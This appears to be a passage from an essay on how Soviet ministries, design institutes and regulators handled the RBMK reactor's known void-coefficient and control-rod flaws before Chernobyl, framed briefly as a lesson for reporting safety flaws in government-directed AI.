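# How state-directed technical institutions suppress known safety flaws: the RBMK reactor and government-controlled AI

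## The RBMK reactor, its two flaws and the bodies responsible for it

The RBMK (from the Russian for "high-power channel reactor") is a Soviet nuclear power reactor that uses graphite to slow neutrons and ordinary water to remove heat. Soviet institutes designed it in the mid-1960s, the first one started up near Leningrad in 1973, and by the spring of 1986 fifteen were running at five power stations. On 26 April 1986, the newest reactor at the Chernobyl station in Ukraine exploded during a test, a few seconds after an operator pressed the emergency stop button.

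Two features of the RBMK design did most to make the Chernobyl accident possible. Boiling could speed up the chain reaction, and inserting the shutdown rods could add to it for a few seconds. Soviet engineers had found both flaws before the accident, but the people in Chernobyl's control room had no effective warning of either. The state owned the design institutes, the power stations and the regulator, so its failure to use what it knew has more to do with institutions than with reactors. This matters for artificial intelligence too, because governments test advanced AI systems and may come to build or direct them. An official who finds a flaw in one will need somewhere to report it and someone obliged to act on the report.

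The fullest technical record in English is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, by a safety advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It reprints two Soviet reports from 1991. The first, by a commission of the Soviet nuclear regulator under N. A. Shteynberg, put much of the blame on the designers. The second is by a working group under A. A. Abagyan, whose members included the heads at the time of the two institutes behind the design. The working group listed both flaws among the reactor's drawbacks, which strengthens the evidence for them because the institutes had good reason to resist the commission's account.

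### Keeping a chain reaction steady

When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron it usually splits, giving off heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of these leak out of the core, some end up in steel, water or control rods, and some split further nuclei. Engineers write k for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At k = 1 the power holds steady. Reactivity, written ρ, measures the distance from that balance:

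ρ = (k − 1) / k

The reaction grows when reactivity is positive and dies away when it is negative. Operators and automatic controls hold reactivity near zero by moving rods of boron carbide, a strong neutron absorber, in and out of the core.

If every neutron appeared at the instant of fission, nobody could do this. One generation of neutrons in a graphite reactor lasts roughly a thousandth of a second. With k at only 1.001, the power would multiply by 1.001 each generation, growing by a factor of about 2.7 in one second and about 20,000 in ten.

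Delayed neutrons make it possible to control the reactor. About 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 fission come from the fragments of the split nucleus, after delays that range from a fraction of a second to minutes. Their share of the total is called β. At k = 1.001 the chain reaction cannot grow without these neutrons, so the power takes about a minute to multiply by 2.7, which is slow enough for motor-driven rods to keep up.

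The protection lasts only while reactivity stays below +1β. Above that point the prompt neutrons, those released at once, sustain a growing reaction by themselves, which is why engineers quote reactivity in units of β. If β is 0.005 and reactivity reaches +2β, the prompt neutrons alone have an excess of about 0.005 per generation. At a thousand generations per second, the power would grow almost 150-fold in one second (1.005 to the power of 1,000) if nothing opposed it.

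A power surge partly limits itself, because uranium captures more neutrons without splitting as it heats up. According to the Abagyan group, each degree of fuel heating in the RBMK removes 0.000012 of reactivity, so the fuel must get about 400 °C hotter to cancel one β.

### Why boiling can speed up an RBMK

Neutrons leave a splitting nucleus at high speed, but slow neutrons are far more likely than fast ones to split uranium-235. Most power reactors therefore need a moderator, a material whose light nuclei slow neutrons through collisions.

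In most of the world's power reactors, water both slows the neutrons and carries off the heat. If such a reactor gets a little too hot, more of its water boils. Steam at working pressure is about a twentieth as dense as water, so neutrons meet fewer nuclei to slow them. More neutrons stay fast and fewer cause fission, so the power drops and the boiling subsides. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, this self-correction is a basic safety feature of most Western reactors.

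The RBMK cools its fuel with water and slows neutrons mostly with graphite. Water flows up through some 1,660 vertical tubes in a stack of graphite blocks, boiling as it passes the fuel. The water affects the neutrons mainly by absorbing some of them. If more of it boils, less remains in the tubes to absorb neutrons, while the graphite slows them as before. More slow neutrons reach the uranium, the power rises, and the extra heat boils more water.

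Reactor engineers call steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity divided by the change in the share of coolant volume that consists of steam. A positive coefficient means that boiling speeds the reaction up. In the RBMK the coefficient depends on what the core contains, and it can take either sign. From studies made after the accident, the IAEA gave these values:

| Core | Reactivity change per 1% more steam | Effect of losing all the water |
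|---|---|---|
| Fresh fuel | −0.00013 | −2β |
| Steady refuelling | +0.00020 to +0.00025 | +4β to +5β |

Multiplying the middle column by 100 gives a total effect of −0.013 for fresh fuel and +0.020 to +0.025 later on. Comparing those totals with the right-hand column shows that β falls from about 0.0065 to about 0.005. It falls because used fuel contains plutonium, which yields fewer delayed neutrons than uranium-235. Burning the fuel thus makes the void effect more dangerous, because the effect adds more reactivity and less reactivity is needed to reach +1β.

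The coefficient changes sign because operators remove absorbers from the core as the fuel burns. A fresh core holds more reactivity than the control rods can restrain, so operators first fill 230 to 240 fuel channels with fixed absorbing rods, as the Belarusian nuclear researcher Malko describes in *The Chernobyl Reactor*. The water in the tubes helps a little to slow neutrons, and neutrons travel farther through steam than through water. While the core is still full of boron absorbers, the reaction therefore loses more neutrons than it gains when the water boils away. Operators gradually replace the fixed absorbers with fuel assemblies, which raises the uranium in the core from about 165 to 192 tonnes. Once most of the boron is gone, water is one of the main absorbers left, so boiling it away leaves more neutrons for the uranium. Control rods are also absorbers, so pulling them out raises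 the coefficient further.

The Shteynberg commission attributed the high positive void effect to economics, saying the designers wanted as much energy as possible from each load of fuel. The remedy was to leave absorbers in the core permanently and pay for more enriched uranium to compensate. After the accident, the RBMK stations installed 80 to 90 fixed absorbers per reactor, kept more control rods in the core and raised the fuel's uranium-235 content from 2% to 2.4%. These changes reduced the void effect to about +1β, according to the World Nuclear Association.

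A reactor with a positive void coefficient can still be stable, because other effects, such as fuel heating, reduce reactivity as power rises. Stability depends on the power coefficient, which is the sum of all such effects when the power changes. The RBMK's fast power coefficient stayed negative under normal operating conditions, and the reactors ran for years. The void effect outweighed the others only when there were few absorbers in the core, as at Chernobyl, where the reactor was also at very low power. An engineer could therefore know that the void coefficient was positive and still believe, without obvious absurdity, that the reactor was safe.

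The designers' safety calculations encouraged that belief. The worst accident they planned for was the rupture of a large pipe that fed water to the core. According to the Shteynberg commission, they calculated that reactivity would climb to +2β as the water began to boil off, then fall below zero as the channels emptied, shutting down the reactor. In calculations from 1980 onwards, reactivity climbed to +5β.

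### How the shutdown rods could add reactivity

Chernobyl's fourth reactor had 211 control rods, each in its own water-filled channel. Most entered from above, but 24 short ones entered from below. A standard rod had a boron carbide absorbing section about 5 m long, with a 4.5 m graphite "displacer" hanging beneath it on a telescopic link.

The graphite displacer was there to keep water from filling the space the absorber left as it rose out of the core. Graphite absorbs many fewer neutrons than water, so with the displacer in place, moving a rod changed reactivity more and the reactor wasted fewer neutrons.

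The problem was that the graphite displacer was only 4.5 m long, while the core was 7 m high. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 m of water above it in the channel and 1.25 m below. The tip of the absorber was at the top edge of the core.

When the stop signal came, the whole assembly moved down at about 0.4 m per second. Boron replaced water at the top of the core and weakened the reaction there, but graphite replaced water at the bottom. Water absorbs neutrons and graphite hardly does, so the reaction at the bottom strengthened. At a constant speed, the displacer needed about 3 seconds to push out the last of the lower water column (1.25 ÷ 0.4). The absorber had to travel 5.75 m to reach the same zone, which took more than 14 seconds. For over ten seconds after the order to shut down, the bottom of each such channel therefore absorbed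 fewer neutrons than it had before.

The control rods took 18 seconds to insert fully. The IAEA attributed this mainly to the tight fit of each rod in its channel, where the water damped its movement. After the accident, Soviet engineers fitted an emergency system that inserts its rods in under 2.5 seconds.

Whether the reactor as a whole gained or lost reactivity in those first seconds depended on the starting position of the rods and on where in the core the neutrons were. A rod already partway in has no water column beneath its displacer to push out, and its absorber moves at once through a region full of neutrons. The distribution of neutrons matters because an RBMK core is so large, 7 m high and nearly 12 m across, that distant parts of it influence one another only weakly. The Shteynberg commission cited estimates that a layer between 0.7 and 2 m high could sustain a chain reaction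 of its own. In the worst case, nearly all the rods are at the top, and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons strongly, has suppressed the reaction in the middle of the core, leaving one peak of activity above and another below. The descending rods then weaken the upper peak and strengthen the lower one. As the lower part heats up, its water boils, and the positive void coefficient increases reactivity further.

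Engineers call an emergency shutdown a scram, and this initial rise the positive scram effect. The mechanism is not in dispute, but how much it contributed to the reactor's destruction is. The Abagyan group compared three largely independent computer models of the accident. In all three, reactivity dips for about a second after the button is pressed and then climbs. The calculated surges were 3.5, about 9 and about 80 times the starting power. None of the models reproduces the runaway that the plant's instruments registered three seconds after the button was pressed. The IAEA's advisory group judged the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". It declined to go further because a defect able to cause such an accident was intolerable whether or not it had caused this one. That seems the right approach here too, since what matters for the institutions is that the defect was real and engineers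 had found it.

Graphite and water can be used together without this defect. In a 1965 draft design, the rods had absorbers and displacers 7 m long, enough to cover the full height of the core. Later versions shortened the absorbers of most rods to 6 m and then to 5 m. The replacement rods installed after 1986 leave no column of water at the bottom.

Operators tracked the control rods with the operating reactivity margin (ORM), which expresses the absorbing power of the rods in the core as an equivalent number of fully inserted standard rods. Chernobyl's rules called for an immediate shutdown at an ORM of 15. When the ORM is low, most rods are near the top, and both flaws are at their worst.

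### The two ministries and their institutes

The Soviet Council of Ministers approved the first RBMK station by decree in September 1966 and divided the work between two ministries. No company designed the reactor or sold it to a customer. Six bodies matter for what followed.

| Body | What it was | Its part in the RBMK |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Medium Machine Building | The secret nuclear weapons ministry | Answered for the reactor's design, research and fuel |
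| Ministry of Power | The electricity ministry | Ran the Chernobyl plant and answered for the design and construction of stations as a whole |
| Chief Design Engineer | The institute NIKIET, under the weapons ministry, or its head | Designed the reactor, including its control rods |
| Scientific Manager | The Kurchatov Institute of Atomic Energy in Moscow | Answered for the reactor's physics |
| Chernobyl plant | A station with four RBMKs | Operated the reactors under written procedures |
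| Regulator | The State Committee for the Supervision of Nuclear Power Safety | Approved safety documents and supervised compliance |

Some of the names vary between sources. INSAG-7 translates the weapons ministry's deliberately bland title as "Intermediate Sized Machinery". It also mentions a General Designer, which is easy to confuse with the Chief Design Engineer. The General Designer was the institute Gidroproekt, which designed the rest of the station.

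The Shteynberg commission gives two accounts of the regulator's history that are not fully consistent, and it did not reconcile them. In one, the State Committee was a division of the weapons ministry until 1984. In the other, the committee was founded three years before the accident and even then belonged to the same state authorities that built nuclear plants and generated the electricity. In either account, no independent regulator examined the RBMK while it was being designed.

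This division of labour separated the people likely to discover a flaw in the reactor's physics from the people who would have to operate the reactor with that flaw. NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute did the calculations, while the engineers who decided hour by hour how many control rods to withdraw worked for the Ministry of Power. A warning had to pass from the institutes to the ministry, and then into the operating procedures used in the control room.

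### Five points at which knowledge of a flaw can stop

The record shows at least five different failures on that route, not all of them cover-ups, and the RBMK case includes an example of each.

- Nobody investigates. The Shteynberg commission found no calculation or measurement of the void coefficient below half power. Chernobyl's fourth reactor was at about 6% of full power when the final test began.
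- Somebody investigates but does not understand the result. Malko cites a document in which the Chief Design Engineer's organisation held that the rods could add reactivity only when the neutrons were concentrated towards the bottom of the core. Just before the accident they were concentrated towards the top.
- Those who understand do not pass it on. An RBMK at Leningrad suffered a serious accident in 1975, and the IAEA found that Chernobyl's operating staff were not aware of its nature and causes.
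- The warning goes out and nobody acts on it. In 1984 the Chief Design Engineer's organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit the number of rods that operators could withdraw completely. The limit never came into force.
- The public account leaves the flaw out. When Soviet experts explained the accident to an international meeting in Vienna in August 1986, they did not disclose the fault in the rods.

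Only two of these, withholding a known danger and leaving it out of the public account, can amount to concealment. The other three can happen in an organisation with no secrets, and they need different remedies. Publishing every document would not have produced a measurement nobody had made, and a larger research budget would not have put the 1984 limit into force.

Telling the failures apart requires knowing what particular people believed at the time, and the evidence for that is often thin. The Shteynberg commission wrote that the designers were "well aware of the possible dangerous consequences" of the reactor's characteristics, but one page later it supposed that they "did not understand that they could lead to a disaster". The first statement suggests that the designers withheld what they knew, and the second that they honestly misjudged the danger. Both may be true if the designers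 knew of the hazard but never worked out its size, and the commission did conclude that they had made no quantitative estimate.

The commission reported that the Chief Design Engineer's organisation had informed all the plants about the rods, but that the designers had not explained the danger to operating personnel. These statements can both be true if the plants' offices received the warning and did not pass it on to the operators. Malko, however, writes that RBMK operators knew of the effect and called it the "end-rods effect". If he is right, some operators knew it existed, but they may not have been told that it could defeat an emergency shutdown.

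## How Soviet ministries approved a reactor that broke their safety rules

In 1975, eleven years before the accident, Soviet officials approved the design of Chernobyl's "second stage", its third and fourth reactors. They could have caught both flaws in the design documents. The USSR had by then issued safety rules for nuclear power stations, and the RBMK broke them. The Shteynberg commission reconstructed the approval from the design files. As the regulator's own commission, it had a motive to blame the designers, but it also wrote that the regulatory authorities had been "just as lax".

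### Why Chernobyl got RBMKs

In 1967 a state design institute drew up three alternatives for Chernobyl: an RBMK, a gas-cooled graphite reactor, and a pressurised-water reactor with its whole core inside one steel vessel. The RBMK came last on engineering and economic factors, though its development was further along. The two ministries chose the gas-cooled reactor in September 1968, then switched to the RBMK nine months later because its equipment was easier to obtain.

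The Council of Ministers had already favored the RBMK. Before anyone had built one, its 1966 plan assigned the design 8 of the 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity it wanted by 1977, so factories presumably had orders for the parts. In 1984, a captain in the KGB, the Soviet security police, recorded a conversation with a nuclear power specialist. *Information about an Interview with Trusted Individual "Zh. V.A."* (Nikifiorov, 1984) reports that the specialist thought the country still had to build RBMKs because it could not make enough vessel reactors.

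The weapons ministry's own science council approved the RBMK design for Leningrad in October 1967, and nobody revised the design for any later unit. So when the Council of Ministers approved Chernobyl's second stage on 1 December 1975, it accepted an eight-year-old design, although the rules in force were much newer. The decree came one day after the accident at Leningrad, too soon for anyone to have learned from it.

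### The missing list of violations

The General Safety Provisions of 1973 and the Nuclear Safety Regulations of 1974 allowed exceptions for an unusual reactor. Under Article 3.1.6 of the 1974 regulations, designers had to list every violation in the technical safety report and get each one authorised by the State Committee for the Supervision of Nuclear Power Safety. With a complete list, the committee could have refused to authorise a violation, or authorised it on a condition such as an extra alarm or a limit in the operating procedures.

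Gidroproekt assembled the design documents in 1974, and NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute approved the safety report, which did not list the design's violations of the safety rules. Since "officially there were no violations", as the commission put it, nobody worked out how to compensate for them. The omission also affected the control room, because the operating documents had to be based on a description of a reactor that met the rules.

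Three state bodies approved the report in 1975: the public health committee in January, the mining safety committee's nuclear department in March, and the State Committee in May. The 1973 provisions had left their scope for RBMKs to be decided plant by plant, and a resolution settled only on 2 July that Chernobyl's second stage had to meet both sets of rules. In May the regulators could perhaps have said that nobody had told them which requirements applied. They could no longer say this when the Council of Ministers approved the design five months after the resolution, and the State Committee never authorised a violation.

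The commission found breaches of nine articles of the 1974 regulations, including these:

| Article | Requirement | What the commission found |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1.8 | Alarms when important quantities approach dangerous values | No alarm or automatic shutdown for a low ORM |
| 3.2.2 | A power coefficient that is preferably never positive, or else proof that the reactor is safe | A coefficient that could be positive, and no proof |
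| 3.3.21 | A fast emergency system, with an analysis of what triggers it | Rods that took 18 to 21 seconds, and no analysis |
| 3.3.26 | Quick and reliable shutdown when an operator presses the emergency button | Rods that could first add reactivity |
| 3.3.28 | Proof that the emergency rods are numerous and fast enough, and leave no part of the core able to run by itself | Absorbers too short to cover the height of the core |

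Article 3.2.2 is the most revealing because it called a non-positive power coefficient "desirable" rather than mandatory. Designers who could not achieve one had to prove that the reactor was safe anyway. For the RBMK, that proof would have needed the missing low-power calculations.

Researchers did some of the missing work after the accident by calculating how the rods performed at different values of the ORM. With a margin of about 30 rods, an emergency shutdown strongly reduced reactivity. At 15, the lowest value the rules allowed, it removed less than 1β in the first six seconds. At 7, it added reactivity for the first eight seconds. The commission doubted that the designers had known this, because if they had, they could hardly have relied on a written instruction about the ORM to keep the reactor safe.

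### What the designers gave up for output

The commission blamed the large void effect on a saving that came from high burnup, which means drawing as much energy as possible from fuel before replacing it. The 1965 draft called for uranium enriched to 2%, but the first reactors ran on 1.8%. They proved unstable and hard to control, so in 1976 officials decided to go back to 2%. The void effect still approached +5β as burnup rose. The IAEA's advisory group warned that plants could repeat the mistake after 1986, because the new 2.4% fuel would keep its benefit only if nobody used it to extend burnup.

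The shortening of the absorbers was one of several changes between the draft and the finished reactor:

| | 1965 draft | Technical design | First reactors | Chernobyl Units 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control rods in total | 212 | 179 | 179 | 211 |
| Emergency rods among them | 68 | 20 | 21 | 24 |
| Absorber length of most rods | 7 m | 6 m | 5 m | 5 m |
| Fuel enrichment | 2% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 2% |

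The fall from 68 emergency rods to 24 was less serious than it looks, because emergency rods in the reactor as built moved no faster than the others, and staff could turn one into an ordinary control rod and back again. The bigger problem was that the RBMK had no separate set of fast rods.

The commission gave no reason for the cuts, so thrift is only a guess. In its 1984 letter about the rods, NIKIET cited insufficient testing, rather than cost, as a reason for rejecting one alternative, a rod with no graphite displacer.

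In their documentation for the emergency system, the designers noted that an RBMK station would supply a large share of the electricity on its grid. They wrote that this made it "unacceptable" to follow the traditional principle, in which an emergency signal drops the rods and stops the reaction. Their system would instead lower the power at a controlled rate and keep the station running. It would drop all the rods only if the plant lost its entire electricity supply.

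The designers were solving a real problem, since a grid that suddenly loses a large station can black out, and a nuclear station itself needs electricity for its pumps. But Article 3.3.29 required an analysis of any case in which the system could stop a protective action before completing it, and the commission found no analysis of what would happen if the signal disappeared partway through. It concluded that the designers had judged the emergency system by how well it served the grid.

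Chernobyl ran under the same pressure. Every fuel channel has a joint between steel and zirconium pipes, and some of these joints had ruptured. In *Report from Colonel M.A. Turko*, Turko (1984) told the KGB's office near the plant that the station had not shut down when this happened, because the power ministry ran it as part of the grid for the European USSR. Leningrad had avoided such ruptures by fitting a reinforcing sleeve over each joint. According to Nikifiorov's informant, the other stations did not have the sleeves because the factory could not make enough of the better joints and still meet its production plan.

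Cost was also an argument against a containment building, the sealed structure that encloses most Western reactors. It would have added 25 to 30% to the price of a plant, according to Reason's *Chernobyl Wasn't a Nuclear Disaster—It Was a Communist Disaster* (2026). At Chernobyl, some of the cooling pipework ran outside the sealed rooms, and deflecting plates would direct radioactive steam from a burst pipe into the open air. The designers justified this by estimating that a child nearby would receive a thyroid dose of 2.1 rem, but they considered only a burst pipe, not the destruction of the core. The commission declined to say whether a containment building would have held in 1986, because nobody had studied the question seriously.

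### The regulator inside the ministry

If the commission's note on the approval is right, the State Committee, which alone could authorise violations, was still part of the weapons ministry in 1975, so a safety report that NIKIET had approved went to another part of NIKIET's own ministry. To refuse it, the committee would have had to oppose its own minister over a reactor that the Council of Ministers had ordered. The other two reviewers, a mining inspectorate and a public health committee, were outside the ministry but probably did not redo the Kurchatov Institute's physics.

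By late 1984 the regulatory committee had left the weapons ministry, and expert commissions had drawn up measures to bring the existing RBMKs partly into line with the safety rules. An interdepartmental council on nuclear power approved the measures on 28 December, almost eleven months after NIKIET's letter about the rods. The experts had accepted that the reactors broke the rules, yet they ignored some of the characteristics that would matter in the Chernobyl accident sixteen months later. This suggests that moving the regulator out of the ministry was not enough, and it gives some reason for caution about the IAEA group's belief that an independent review "would surely" have exposed the design faults. It does not refute that belief, because the council does not seem to have been independent of the departments it was reviewing.

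### How secrecy worked

Officials routinely classified information about accidents. In September 1982 a fuel channel ruptured in Chernobyl's first reactor, and the authorities kept the details secret, including an early report by the KGB (1982). Tykhyy's *From Archives of VUChK-GPU-NKVD-KGB*, a summary of files that Ukraine's security service published in 2001, describes what followed. A commission from the nuclear industry concluded that radioactivity outside the plant had returned to normal by late October. Scientists from the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences disagreed, because near a village 5 km away they had found particles hundreds of times more radioactive than the permitted level, which they thought could kill. The KGB reported this to the head of the Ukrainian Communist Party in a document marked "top secret" and "personally", and added that there was no sign of panic or rumours.

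In 1985 the power minister, Anatoly Mayorets, ruled that information about the energy industry's harmful effects on workers, the public or the environment was unsuitable for publication, according to Reason. In February 1986 Radio Kiev was still telling listeners that no Soviet nuclear plant had ever had an incident. The historian Marples (1986) quotes such claims at length in *Chernobyl and Nuclear Power in the USSR*, but he based most of the book on published Soviet sources and noted that the Soviet press had criticised the Chernobyl plant. Journalists evidently had some freedom to write about a plant's problems, as long as they did not report accidents.

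Secret institutes used post box numbers instead of their names in correspondence. In the translation of the 1984 letter on the website Forgotten Chernobyl, NIKIET appears as post box A-7291 and the Kurchatov Institute as post box A-1758, while the power stations are listed by name. The codes hid from outsiders who had designed what, but the letter was still sent to the plants, and Chernobyl's director was on the mailing list.

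The separation between ministries probably did more damage than the codes. In 1971, when the government was deciding to build at Chernobyl, the KGB prepared a memorandum on the safety of the reactors. The KGB had to rely on published material and what Ukraine's energy ministry could supply. According to the memorandum, safety regulations and other details were in Moscow, with the Soviet energy ministry and "other specialized organizations". The Ukrainian ministry had no further information and had never run a nuclear plant.

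Professional identity may have reinforced the divide. In *Organizational Culture and Professional Identities in the Soviet Nuclear Power Industry*, Schmid (2008) traces, with some scepticism, the supposed split between nuclear specialists (*atomshchiki*) and power engineers (*energetiki*). She also asks why these experts did not resist the state authorities more.

### What the KGB reported

The KGB answered to neither ministry, so it could report problems without going through them. Its officers did so for years, with little result. In February 1976 Chernobyl received defective pipes for its water circulation system. According to LB.ua (2026), the plant's director sent them on for assembly when he should have returned them. The KGB told the regional party committee, but defective pipes kept arriving.

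Three years later the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, took a similar complaint to the party's Central Committee. In the KGB's *Construction Flaws at the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant* (1979), he warned that builders had set supporting pillars for the second unit up to 100 mm out of position, and that such faults could lead to accidents. This time, according to the correspondence in *Construction Flaws*, the power minister responded by appointing a commission to investigate, but he put his own deputy in charge.

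Later reports concerned the design as well as the building work. According to an October 1984 memorandum in Tykhyy's summary, cooling for the main circulation pumps fell about 39% short of the norm. Gidroproekt knew of this fault from the first reactor and was repeating it in the fifth and sixth. In May 1983, Samoilov (1983) had called Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl the most dangerous stations in the country in *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, because their older units had no emergency system for flooding the core and engineers could not add a protective shell to an RBMK.

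Samoilov, Nikifiorov and Turko mention neither the void coefficient nor the rods. Samoilov's omission of the rods is unsurprising, since he wrote before the tests of late 1983. But Turko wrote in August 1984, six months after NIKIET's letter about the rods, and his specialists told him about corroding pipes, missing backup power and bad joints. The KGB's network seems to have been good at collecting complaints about visible problems but poor at collecting information about the reactor's physics. However, Ukraine's security service chose which files to publish, and an unpublished one may mention the rods.

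### Secrecy, central planning or ignorance?

Writers who otherwise disagree about nuclear power blame Soviet secrecy for the Chernobyl accident. Reason, which favours nuclear power, traces it to "central planning and totalitarian secrecy". In *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons of the Chernobyl Disaster?*, Lyman (2026), a critic of the American nuclear industry, lists bad design, production pressure and weak regulation among the causes, but "above all, excessive secrecy". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise holds that the authorities suppressed what small technical circles knew.

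Secrecy explains what happened after the approval better than it explains the approval itself. The officials who signed in 1975 had the safety report and could see that it had no list of violations. Secrecy did harm by hiding the report from outsiders who might have asked about the list, and accidents from operators who could have learned from them.

Central planning accounts for more of the approval. It helps explain why the ministries chose the reactor that ranked last, and why a factory's output target prevented Chernobyl from getting better joints. But institutions can also cut safety to save money without central planning. Lyman criticizes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created to separate regulation from promotion, for permitting a reactor without a containment structure in March 2026, and he thinks the motive was cost.

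The main argument that the flaws were unknown is that Soviet engineers lacked the computing to predict them. Predicting how an RBMK would behave required a three-dimensional model of neutrons, heat and water flow changing over time. Soviet computers and software were badly outdated, and such models became available only shortly before the accident. This is a fair defence of the engineers who designed the reactor in the 1960s, but it is weaker for 1975, because staff at Leningrad had been measuring the void coefficient since 1973. By 1980 NIKIET had described in a study how a low ORM and high burnup made the reactor's behaviour worse, but Chernobyl's fourth reactor still started up in 1983 with the old control rods.

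Poor computing can't explain the missing list either. Nobody needed a computer to see that the emergency rods took 18 seconds to insert, or that the file contained no proof that the reactor was safe with a positive power coefficient. Under the 1974 regulations, the lack of that proof was itself a violation that the designers had to declare.

Schmid (2011) rejects the idea that Chernobyl was a disaster waiting to happen. She points to continuing efforts to improve design, training and communication between organisations, and argues that what the industry considers "safe enough" always depends partly on its institutions.

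## The control rod tests of 1983 and what Chernobyl's operators were told

At the end of 1983, physicists starting up two new reactors found that the control rods could add reactivity as they entered the core. The reactors were the first unit at Ignalina in Lithuania, a more powerful version of the RBMK, and Chernobyl's fourth, which exploded almost two and a half years later. Both institutes behind the design wrote about the result within about two months, and NIKIET sent its letter to the power stations. Yet the engineers in Chernobyl's control room still did not know that their stop button, which inserted the rods, could add reactivity.

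### What the start-up tests measured

Before a new reactor produces useful heat, physicists start a chain reaction at very low power and calibrate the control rods by moving one rod or a small group and recording how the reactivity changes. Inserting a rod should lower reactivity from the first centimetre, but at Ignalina, rods that started from the very top initially raised it.

NIKIET reported the measurements in its letter, which the website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in English:

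| Rods lowered from the top | Largest rise in reactivity | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| One manual control rod | 0.01β | Within the first 1.5 m |
| Four automatic control rods | 0.03β | Within the first 2.5 m |
| 24 emergency rods | 0.03β | Early in their travel |

Physicists had already seen slightly smaller rises while calibrating rods at Chernobyl's third and fourth units. The third unit was running by 1982, so if they calibrated its rods at start-up, as is usual, they saw the effect before the 1983 tests.

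An effect of 0.03β is only 3% of the +1β required for a runaway, but these numbers don't show what would happen if nearly all the rods moved at once. Chernobyl's fourth reactor had about 175 rods that entered from above and carried graphite displacers. If each added as much as the worst manual rod, the total would be about 1.75β, far more than a runaway requires. If each added only as much as the average emergency rod in the Ignalina test, the total would be about 0.2β. Multiplying one rod's effect by the number of rods could not give a reliable answer, because a rod's effect depends on where it is and what the other rods are doing.

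The tests also left out the effect of boiling. A new core is full of fixed absorbers and has a negative void coefficient, and its water is not boiling at start-up. The physicists therefore measured only the rods' own effect, in a core that could not amplify it.

Reassuringly, the physicists saw no rise when they dropped all the rods together, including those already partway in.

### The Kurchatov Institute's warning

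The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's Scientific Manager, was less reassured. The Shteynberg commission quotes the institute's letter of 23 December 1983, which described an ordinary drop in power to 50%, for example when staff switch off one of the two turbines.

Xenon makes this event dangerous. Fission produces iodine, which decays over several hours into xenon, which absorbs neutrons. At steady power, neutrons destroy the xenon about as fast as it forms. When the power drops, fewer neutrons destroy it while the iodine already in the fuel keeps decaying, so xenon builds up. Operators then have to withdraw control rods to keep the reactor going. The xenon also distorts the distribution of power along the height of the core, and the institute expected a peak of up to 1.9 times the average. It warned that an emergency shutdown from that state "may lead to the introduction of positive reactivity",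 and that a more thorough analysis would probably "reveal other dangerous situations".

It proposed that NIKIET redesign the rods to get rid of the water beneath the displacers. It also proposed recalculating how the RBMK would behave in disturbances and accidents, using the rods' measured characteristics. Until then, the operating rules should limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The commission thought these steps might have prevented the accident.

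The example is close to what happened at Chernobyl on 25 April 1986, when the staff held the reactor at half power for about 19 hours and switched off one turbine. The explosion came later and at much lower power, so the example did not predict it exactly. But the institute had said that there were probably other dangerous states, and low power would have been an obvious place to look for them.

INSAG-7 gives the date and number of this letter but not its recipients, and contains no evidence that anyone at Chernobyl received the warning.

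### The letter of 2 February 1984

NIKIET wrote its letter six weeks later, and Chernobyl's director was on the mailing list. Forgotten Chernobyl introduces it, almost certainly by mistake, as a note from Ignalina's operators to the authorities in Moscow. The letterhead carries NIKIET's post box number, and the institute's deputy head, Y. M. Cherkashov, signed it. The Shteynberg commission also cites a NIKIET letter of the same date with the same main recommendation. The attribution matters because a letter from Ignalina would mean that Moscow had ignored a warning from the plant's operators, whereas a letter from NIKIET means that the designers described their own reactor's defect to the people who ran it.

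The recipients included Chernobyl's director, V. P. Brukhanov; the heads of the Kursk, Smolensk and Ignalina stations; and a department head at the Kurchatov Institute. The regulator is not named, but the translator could not fully identify three of the organisations listed by post box number.

Cherkashov correctly explained that as a rod descends, its displacer pushes water out of the bottom of the core. He said this raises reactivity only if the rod starts from its uppermost position and the neutrons are concentrated towards the bottom of the core. In normal operation, he said, up to a few dozen rods are already partway in. When every rod drops, these reduce reactivity at once and offset the rise from the others, which he said was why nobody had ever observed a rise during a full shutdown. "Therefore, we deal with a known phenomenon," he concluded, and decisions on it had already been made.

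This argument holds only if its assumption about the few dozen rods is correct. Cherkashov did not discuss what would happen if operators had withdrawn most of them, which was the danger in the Kurchatov Institute's example. He also did not mention the operating reactivity margin (ORM), although it was operators' only measure of how much absorber was still in the core.

The accident showed that his condition about the neutrons was also wrong. According to the IAEA, descending rods could shift the neutrons downwards whatever their earlier distribution.

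Even the claim that nobody had seen a rise is doubtful. V. P. Volkov, who led the Kurchatov Institute's group on RBMK safety, wrote in 1987 that the Ministry of Power had taken too little notice of "repeated unusual signals" after emergency shutdowns. The signals came from the systems that detect excessive power and rapid power increases. Volkov was arguing that the design had caused the accident, so he may have read more into old records than anyone could have in 1984. If he was right, the plants already had records of symptoms of the positive scram effect, and nobody had asked what caused them.

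A director reading the letter would have learned that the rods had an odd property, that it amounted to a few hundredths of β, that it had never appeared in a real shutdown, and that NIKIET was working on it. The letter contained all the facts he needed to suspect something worse, but he would have had to do the reactor physics himself.

### Testing the limit of 150 rods

Cherkashov's main short-term proposal was to limit the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150 in a standard RBMK and 130 at Ignalina. The other rods would have to stay at least 0.5 m inside the core.

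The Shteynberg commission worked out what this would have allowed. A crew could have kept to the limit with an ORM of only 3 to 5 rods, when the operating procedures required at least 15. A rough count gives the same answer. Of the 211 rods in Chernobyl's fourth reactor, 187 entered from above. With 150 of them fully out, 37 would remain, each with 0.5 m of its 5 m absorber in the core:

37 × 0.5 / 5 = 3.7 equivalent rods

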